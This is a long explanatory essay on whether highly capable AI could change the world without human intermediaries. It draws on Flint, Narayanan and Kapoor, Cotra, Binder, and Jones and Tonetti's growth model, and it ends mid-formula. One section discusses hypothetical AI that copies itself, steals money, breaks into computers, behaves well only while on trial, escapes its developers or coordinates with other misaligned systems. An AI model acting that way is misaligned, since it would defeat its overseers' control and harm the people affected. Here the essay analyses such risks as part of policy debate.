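# Whether a highly capable AI system could change the world without human intermediaries, and what counts as changing it

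## The question and the parts people play in powerful systems

AI systems do most of what they do in the world through people. Someone reads the output and acts on it, someone else keeps the servers running, and a bank, an employer or a regulator allows the arrangement. A human intermediary is a person whose decision, action, maintenance work or permission an AI system's effect depends on. Researchers in AI safety and in economics disagree about whether a highly capable system could do without all such people. The answer affects how fast AI could change the world and who could stop it.

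Alex Flint (2021), then an independent researcher, asked in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* how little a person needs to believe to think that AI deserves attention. He observed that every powerful system people have built so far uses people as building blocks, meaning components without which the system stops performing its function. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems with no people in them. Flint held that this change alone justifies attention, whatever one thinks about whether AI systems will have goals, whether they will look like agents or tools, and how quickly they will arrive.

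A system is called powerful here if a small change to its design would have a disproportionately large effect on the future of life on the planet. Finance, justice, government and international cooperation all qualify. This definition is looser than the usual one for transformative AI, which requires effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

A court's dependence on people is easy to see. If all its staff vanished overnight, a plaintiff could still walk in with a lawsuit, but nobody would serve the summons on the defendant. The dependence is harder to see in Google's search engine, which answers a single query with no human involvement. But people maintain its software, its data centres, the generators that power them and the routers that connect them. Flint borrows a mathematical term, transitive closure, for the full list of everything a system needs, everything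 those things need in turn, and so on until there is nothing left to add. This list is the system's dependency chain. The search engine's chain includes a huge number of people, and without them it would stop just as surely as the court would, though it would take longer.

Some machines run with nobody inside them. Flint mentions the Curiosity rover on Mars, which can perform a few basic functions unaided, and the Clock of the Long Now, a planned clock that would keep time without human help. Neither is powerful on its own. If the rover influences the future, it does so because people collect and share its data.

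Mars rovers have since become much more independent. On two days in December 2025, NASA's Perseverance drove 456 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned from orbital images and slope data, a job human planners had done by hand for decades. Engineers first tested the commands on a detailed digital copy of the rover (Kuthunur, *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*). Onboard software now makes scheduling decisions on the spot (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). By October 2026, the rover had broken the off-world driving record while mostly steering itself (Farkas, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*). None of this has given the rover power in Flint's sense, because it could drive for years without changing anything on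 Earth if nobody here received its data.

Flint's argument gives no support for the word "soon". He does not explain how an AI system would come to mine its own copper or replace its own failed disks, or estimate when it would. The argument establishes that a system without people would be something new, but not whether anyone can build one.

### Improvement at every level

Flint's second step concerns tinkering. People are good at improving things they can alter and try again, such as aeroplanes, clothing and plumbing, but they have never been able to do this to a human mind. A justice ministry can redesign its forms, buy better software and rewrite its procedures, but its judges' minds stay roughly the same. So no powerful system today can be gradually improved in all its parts. A system without people could be, and Flint expects its power to grow over years or decades, the pace at which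 people usually improve the things they build.

Flint describes three ways such a system might come about. First, engineers could build goal-directed agents, which people would deal with as intelligent entities. Second, firms and states could gradually automate factories, bureaucracies, financial systems and eventually courts, until nobody works in them. In this scenario, which Flint credits to Andrew Critch, people would live inside institutions that run themselves rather than face a rival being. Third, someone could copy the workings of human minds into software, as in Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*. This case differs from the other two because an emulated mind is arguably a person, but Flint includes it because engineers could edit such a mind. That suggests he cares less about whether a system's building blocks are human than about whether anyone can modify them.

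Whichever way it happens, he argues, people will quickly gain power, which they may keep for good or lose to an AI system within minutes. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. He claims that quick gains in power have historically raised existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. He also sees no sign that anyone has chosen a wise pace, because firms roll out machine learning about as fast as ordinary economic incentives lead them to. He concludes only that people could do so many things about this that some of those things would probably help.

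A reader in the comments rejected the historical claim, writing that only two increases in human power, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, could have raised existential risk, and that nuclear weapons probably could not wipe out humanity. That leaves only biological weapons, where the speed of development seems irrelevant. The reader argued that most technology lowers the risk, for instance by helping people cope with a meteor strike. Flint replied that the danger comes from risky technology in the hands of a badly coordinated humanity, and that the precursors of a dangerous technology count as well. The response was that this is circular, because by that standard Michael Faraday's work in the nineteenth century raised existential risk, and only somebody who already thinks AI is dangerous would say so. Flint answered that there have been no existential catastrophes, or nobody would be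 here to discuss them, yet people do assign some risk to bioweapons. They must therefore be judging that risk by something other than past catastrophes, such as how close a poorly coordinated humanity is to disaster.

The charge of circularity is a little unfair, since the essay explicitly sets AI aside when it says that existential risk has grown. But without AI, not much remains beyond the two weapons the objection began with. Flint's last reply correctly shows that a risk can be real without a track record, but this doesn't support the claim under attack, which is about what the track record contains. The objector has the better of this exchange, though the objection weakens only the step from attention to concern and not the observation about building blocks. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave a friendlier verdict of similar scope in his Alignment Newsletter, writing that this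 sort of argument basically works but establishes only that AI risk is worth looking into.

### Deciding, acting, maintaining, permitting

"Building block" is a broad category. In a court, it covers the judge, the officer who delivers the summons and the technician who maintains the records system. An AI system could replace one of them and still need the others, so it helps to separate four parts that a person can play. *Deciding* is choosing the goal or the means to it. *Acting* is carrying out the step that makes a difference outside the system. *Maintaining* is keeping the system and everything it depends on in working order. *Permitting* is letting something go ahead while keeping the ability to refuse it or call it off.

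An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or machines. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the generalist agent that leading companies are trying to build, which would plan, act and pursue goals by itself across almost all tasks that humans can perform. Ordering dinner is a simpler task, but it makes a good test because it includes all four parts.

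Deciding involves setting an objective and working out how to reach it. In online shopping, the consumer does the first and the agent does the second, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In January 2026, an entrepreneur in Bengaluru connected an assistant to the delivery service Swiggy to have tea delivered at five o'clock and grocery baskets filled automatically. The assistant still asked for his final approval before it placed the order, according to NDTV's *It Knows My Schedule*. OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots, can order dinner through DoorDash, but the user reviews and approves every purchase, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* explains. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes a British trial in November 2026 in which a customer told a Papa John's agent about the occasion and the group's dietary needs. The agent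 suggested nine mini margherita pizzas, the group confirmed, and the agent paid from the customer's bank account.

GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* adapts five levels of customer involvement from a review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. At the lowest level, the customer is an operator, who makes every decision and does the work. The next levels are collaborator, consultant and approver. At the highest, the customer is an observer, who monitors outcomes while the AI acts within agreed limits. The pizza customers were approvers of the order and close to observers of the payment. The levels leave out the people who cook and deliver the food, who are needed even when the customer only observes.

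Actions differ in whether software alone can complete them. The agent can make a payment this way. It sends a request, the bank's computers check it and the money moves. Preparing and delivering food takes either human hands or an actuator, a device that lets a computer move or alter something physical, such as a robot arm, a valve or a motorised wheel. Usually a cook makes the meal and a courier brings it, but robots now deliver groceries and fast food in some cities in the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Germany, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*.

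When a machine replaces a courier, somebody still has to look after the machine. Driverless taxis from the American company Waymo cannot move while a door is open, and passengers sometimes leave doors open. According to The Independent's *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open*, a pilot scheme in early 2026 offered one nearby DoorDash driver $6.25 to go and shut a door, plus $5 on proof that it was done. Through another app, tow-truck operators could earn up to $20 for the same service, and they also towed cars that had failed to reach a charger. When the power went out across San Francisco in December 2025, some of the taxis sat in the road and requests for human help spiked. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reported that former drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft have found work cleaning and servicing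 the cars that may replace their old profession. Waymo may fit doors that close themselves, which could end the door-closing job, but the need for upkeep is harder to remove because each door motor adds a part to the dependency chain that can also break.

People often give permission once and in advance, so it is easy to overlook. In the pizza trial, the customer set up a mandate with the bank, choosing limits for each merchant or each period. The bank declines any payment over the limit, the agent cannot override the limit, and the customer can cancel the mandate at any time, according to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*. Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) reports that the trial took place in the regulator's testing scheme, and that in the same week the regulator warned financial firms that their agents must follow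 existing rules.

Cities can also control what moves on their sidewalks. Toronto has barred delivery robots from its sidewalks since 2021, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas. In Glendale, California, a councillor complained to MyJoyOnline that the robots had arrived without anyone asking the city, which was considering a temporary ban. The robots could operate there because the city had not refused them, and the council could change that at its next meeting.

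The law may also attribute an action to a person when an onlooker would see only software acting. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser whose agent can log into a shopper's Amazon account and place orders, and Amazon sued to stop it. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a temporary ban on the agent, holding that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's platform (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The court reasoned that the agent needs a user's direction before it can use Amazon (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), though that does not decide the lawsuit itself. This reasoning offers little guidance for an agent that shops without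 anyone's instructions.

So no human intermediary was involved at the moment of the pizza payment, but people were partly involved in the choice of pizza, and the cooking, the upkeep and the permission all depended on them. The answer also depends on the period considered. An agent with a standing mandate might buy dinner for weeks without anyone stepping in, much as a search engine answers one query unaided, but over years it needs the people who run the bank's computers and the power stations.

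An AI system could depend on a great many people and still be outside their control. Flint points out that the people who serve as a system's building blocks generally cannot influence it or shut it down. The driver who is paid $6.25 to close a taxi door keeps the car moving but has no say in where it goes. A person who permits can refuse, and so can a person who decides, if the approval isn't automatic. Cooks, couriers and technicians mostly have no such power unless they all stop work together.

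### Four views

Much of the disagreement over the larger question is about which of these parts people will keep playing, and for how long. One view is that institutions will limit the speed of change, because firms, professions and regulators take up even finished technology slowly and can withhold permission. A second view, from the economics of production, is that as long as output depends on some tasks that only people can do, those tasks will limit the total, however well machines do the rest. Others think an AI system does not need a body, because it can pay, persuade or direct people to do physical work for it. Some expect machines to take over every task in production, including building and repairing more machines. At its limit, this would produce what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself going if every human died.

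## The view that institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, expect AI to change society about as deeply as electricity did. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, and they see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They leave out military AI and decline to predict anything beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than it was when they wrote.

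A later guide on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reduces the view to a causal claim that many things have to happen before an increase in an AI system's capabilities affects society, and that people can step in at many of those points. They think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

### Where the time goes

Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and daily life. It comes after the stages of invention, which produces new methods, and innovation, which turns those methods into products. In World Bank conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and says what slows each stage.

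| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Products that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
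| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Innovation takes longest where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But that process took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn on the job, in one sector or even one firm at a time.

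The software company Epic released its sepsis prediction tool too early. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that somebody had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques.

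Their main precedent is electrification. Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. The motors worked, but factory owners gained little from them until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained. They could learn how only by experimenting. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first generating station and a clear effect on productivity.

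*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Earlier technologies helped people carry out their own ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking. This is a fair point about electrification in particular, since a motor couldn't help its owner redesign the factory and an AI system might. But design was only part of what took forty years. Owners also had to try out the new layouts in working factories, which takes time however clever the designer is.

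### Capability and power

A highly capable system might still be unable to change much. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think it matters more than intelligence. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI systems must therefore become more powerful.

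People who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody can stop a capable enough system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop it from gaining that power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the commentator dkalish explains that Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends on the institutions, incentives and rules that determine who uses AI and under what constraints.

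Many of the limits on a system therefore lie outside it, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. A drug has to go through trials on people. A hospital may refuse to share its patients' data. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also lists organisational and political change among the possible limits on growth, and predicts that AI's large effects will take a few decades.

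In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but these cities lack a way to get one built. Residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want anyone digging up the street. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against people who get in their way. Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but could not overcome them.

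Nearly everyone in Fukuyama's example, including the gangs, matters because they can refuse permission. He is right that a better design would not win them over, but "no way" is too strong. Some cities do build water systems, so some politicians get past such opponents, and he doesn't explain why a more capable AI system couldn't. Waterworks are also an unusually hard case, because they need money and consent from a whole city. A software company that wants to automate its own programming needs permission from far fewer people.

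In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do, expect it to dissolve human institutions like an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent. The complaint applies to the engineer with the water plan, but not to people who expect AI to bypass institutions without dissolving them.

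Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. According to the LessWrong reply, this is true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. After losing to a computer at chess in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. They predicted, for instance, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Language models have already passed the median member of the public at forecasting, according to the reply, and are closing in on the best human forecasters.

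If the human partner no longer adds anything, they can still refuse, but may have no good grounds to. Narayanan and Kapoor see part of this problem, conceding that when a person must approve every action, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and giving each system access only to what it needs.

### What the figures can show

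In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent three years after the first mass-market product. But most of these people used AI rarely, and only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They argue that user counts measure access to a technology, and that diffusion depends on how long people use it and what for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

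They have another example, which I think cuts both ways. — 

Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, because users no longer had to change their habits. An agent that handles a whole task could leave its user with even less to learn. All these figures also predate the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how quickly AI is spreading now.

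Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000 percent a year. Yet the American economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.75 percent in the first half of 2026, even with double-digit gains in business spending on technology, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

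Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap like this, but a small sector at the start of explosive growth would also produce one, because it would still be too small to change the total much. The twentyfold figure also reflects more efficient algorithms and falling prices for a given level of performance, so firms didn't necessarily get twenty times as much use out of AI.

Productivity figures are also hard to interpret. Syverson (2026) reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. Growth has picked up recently, but according to The Overshoot, that can happen for many reasons, such as better machines, cheaper inputs or people working harder. AI could also spread widely without raising measured productivity much. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where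 competition is so strong that gains from AI can feed an arms race and produce little of value to society.

Their strongest example on jobs is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at anything in particular. Copywriters and translators, by contrast, have had substantial job losses. Employment figures show whether employers keep people on, but not what those people still decide, because a radiologist who signs whatever the software reports is counted the same as one who studies every scan.

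Working machines can spread slowly too. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls watching Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and writing that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company is far bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of reliability, upkeep and thin margins. He also expects Waymo to need years to make most taxis driverless, partly because it must build factories and get regulators' approval. Of these obstacles, only regulatory approval is institutional in Fukuyama's sense. The others are matters of engineering and money, where more capable AI might help more.

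### Delay or prevention

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, accepts that diffusion takes time but thinks this changes little. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he expects physical production to grow very rapidly once machines can build and operate more machines. He points out that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of diffusion is small compared with that uncertainty. He expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like the car. He thinks regulation would slow it, but that if one American state banned the machines, investors would build in a neighboring state, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals.

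Binder disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor only about whether diffusion will take years or decades, since they never claimed that slow diffusion would prevent change altogether. That difference matters to anyone who has to write a law or retrain a workforce. His comparison with skilled workers is plausible for jobs that a newcomer can learn from instructions, but adding skilled workers would not get Fukuyama's waterworks built. The point about rivalry is stronger, because rivalry gives governments a reason to remove the obstacles themselves. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Eli Lifland and other forecasters, the United States and China do this by setting up special economic zones free of some of the usual barriers.

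Ajeya Cotra thinks the delay will be shortest inside the AI industry. In the post that introduced the idea of self-sufficient AI, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. AI is not a highly regulated consumer industry, and AI companies already automate their own research as aggressively as they can. If their suppliers move too slowly, the companies can take over those parts of production.

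Cotra and Narayanan argued about whether institutions set the pace in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Cotra said that the most conservative employers will determine when AI takes the last job, but she worries about where the first explosive consequences will appear. She argued that if AI companies use their systems mainly to build better AI, the rest of the world may see little change for a while and then a great deal at once. Narayanan replied that the effects elsewhere will be gradual whatever happens inside those companies, because AI has to learn much of what it needs through use in the real world.

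The evidence from programming supports Cotra so far. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. But programming is a favourable case, because programmers work in text, can test the results quickly and often work for the company that makes the tool. Cotra's timeline of a couple of years would also have to hold for chip factories and power supply, where the work is physical and AI companies need other people's cooperation.

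### AI that does not wait to be adopted

Diffusion happens through people deciding to use a technology, but an AI system with its own aims might copy itself, steal money or break into computers without anyone having decided to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system must earn access before it can do much damage. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and think developers have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help. They also expect financial controls, safety rules and better computer security to stop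 much of what developers miss. Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and should practise on weak models before strong ones appear.

The advice to prepare for escapes is more convincing than the advice to make systems earn access, because it doesn't rely on anyone withholding access. A trial period removes systems that misbehave openly, but a system that behaves well only while on trial would pass. Organisations may also grant access before a system has earned it. The LessWrong reply notes that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, so this doesn't contradict them, but armed forces are a large exception to a theory about who gets power.

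Cotra also doubts that people could rely on some AI systems to keep others in check, because if many powerful systems are misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions, they might coordinate. She adds that regulation and public preferences restrain helpful uses more than harmful ones.

### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because they expect slow effects even from rapid progress. By their reasoning, most AI news is not evidence for or against it. But Narayanan has named some developments that would shift his view. One is an AI system that learns a messy real-world job, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in a lab. Another is a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough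 for people to want to use it.

OpenAI's dots come close to this second description, although the user still approves every purchase. Narayanan could reply that this approval is needed because mistakes are costly, which was his point about reliability. Even so, he said that such an assistant would significantly change his evaluation, and existing assistants have come much closer to it since then.

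He would also take it as very strong evidence if AI companies let their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move significant amounts of money. Letting them write most of a company's code falls short of that. In a footnote to the guide, he and Kapoor add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This caveat fits poorly with their claim that the important limits lie outside the systems, where self-improvement can't affect them.

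Binder's and Cotra's predictions can't be tested yet, because they concern what happens once AI is more capable than it is now. Cotra would be wrong if, five years after AI became able to do all the work of producing chips and power, the industry still relied on people for most of it. Binder's comparison with skilled workers would fail if cheap and competent AI workers were available and firms still took decades to reorganise around them. If capable agents escaped their developers' control but kept failing to get money or computing power, that would suggest Narayanan and Kapoor's outside limits hold even for AI that acts without being adopted.

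## The view that tasks left to people limit growth

Even if every institution allowed it and AI systems spread as fast as anyone could install them, the economy might still grow slowly, because some work would need people and everything else would have to wait for them. Economists call a task that holds up all the others a weak link. Michael Kremer put the idea into a model of economic development in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Conversable Economist. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle, and no other part could make up for them.

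The last 150 years give this view some support. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and electric power, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the productivity of people who use computers has grown far less.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a model to explain this record and work out how AI might change it. They revised the paper in March 2026 and still describe its numbers as preliminary.

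### Tasks, people and machines

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a long list of tasks. On a farm, the list would include tilling the soil and planting the seed. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people and machines complete, total output Y is

Y = Z × [ Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula raises the amount of each task to a power, weights it by the task's importance (αᵢ), adds up the results and then undoes the power. Z stands for anything else that raises productivity, such as better-quality goods. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, and every task is essential whenever σ is below one.

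If two tasks are equally important and σ is 0.5, 100 units of each give a total output of 100. Increasing the first task tenfold raises the total only to about 182, and no further increase can raise it above 200. Halving the second task instead cuts the total from 100 to 67.

Either people or machines can perform a task:

Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

Here Kᵢ is the capital (machines, buildings and software) that firms assign to the task, and Lᵢ is the labour. One unit of capital can complete aᵢ of the task, and one unit of labour can complete bᵢ. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so they automate a task when capital becomes cheaper than labour. A machine can therefore replace a person completely within a task, although no task can completely replace another. The list of tasks never changes, because Jones and Tonetti count a new technology as a new way of doing an old task. For example, farmers first tilled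 the soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

### What a free task is worth

The model gives a simple answer to the question of what happens when AI makes one kind of work free and unlimited. In a competitive market, the share of total spending that goes to task i is

sᵢ = αᵢ (Yᵢ/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

leaving out Z, which does not change here. These shares add up to one. Now let a task with share s become unlimited, while the inputs to all the other tasks stay as they were. The exponent is negative, so the unlimited task's term shrinks to zero and drops out of the sum. The remaining terms made up a fraction 1−s of the old sum, and they are now all of the new one. Undoing the power gives

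new output ÷ old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the gain is simply 1/(1−s). A task with 2 percent of spending adds about 2 percent to output, one with half of spending doubles it, and one with 90 percent multiplies it by ten. Other values of σ give very different answers:

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
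| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. In slides for a May talk on *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concluded that infinite software would make Americans only 2 percent richer. The gain would be less than 1 percent with the paper's elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3.

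Jones and Tonetti then suppose that all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, becomes free. They put its share at a third of GDP, and their formula gives a gain of 19 percent (the paper prints 18). According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay also gives 19 percent but assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The essay's result is consistent with a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, making half of all inputs free would double GDP.

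Much depends on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital as a whole substitutes for labour. One review of many such estimates settled on 0.3, while two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because they include the extra substitution that firms achieve by automating more tasks. They also point to the share of income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew rapidly. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share on it as its price fell. This is good evidence about computers that each took over a narrow range of work, but weaker evidence about machines that can also learn the next task.

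### What automation did in the past

Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital used to produce it. In American private business, it grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into a baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks, and a boost from machines:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

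For private business, they find that the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's 35 percent share of income and adding the baseline gives the 1.2 percent. They did the same for farming since 1950, and for carmaking, retail, software and computers from 1987 to 2017. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every case, and at least 9.5 in computers.

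Automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950. Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving.

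To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated in each decade, but no such data existed. So they asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In the January version of the paper, they warned that the use of ChatGPT was the main weakness in their results.

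The March version includes a test of how much its result depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation need not explain much growth. The results have also changed between versions. In January the gap was at least 5 points, and freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributed around half of past growth to automation. Machines plausibly improve faster than people, but the exact figure is not yet reliable.

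### Two speeds and three endings

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and puts more money into research. This feedback accelerates growth, but weak links slow the acceleration.

Where it ends depends on whether people keep any tasks for good:

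| Tasks that people keep | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes, with infinite income at a finite date |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Rises to a high rate or explodes, depending on how fast machines improve |
| 3% of all tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve |

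In the last row, all income goes to the people who perform 3 percent of tasks, because machines supply unlimited amounts of the other 97 percent, so those tasks cost nothing. The equations no longer describe a real economy when income becomes infinite, as in the first row, because land and natural resources would run short first. The first row is the only one where production needs no human labour and the only one where growth explodes no matter how slowly machines improve.

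The timing depends on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the January version, output was 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. In both versions the three paths look nearly the same for about 75 years, so whether people keep a few tasks forever would make little difference during that time.

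In March, Jones and Tonetti added a second case, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In this case, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a newer calculation that Jones presented in May has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti call this explosion notably slow, which it is compared with what the feedback would do without weak links, but an economy growing at 13 percent doubles in under six years.

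They condense the difference between the two cases into one number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ current growth

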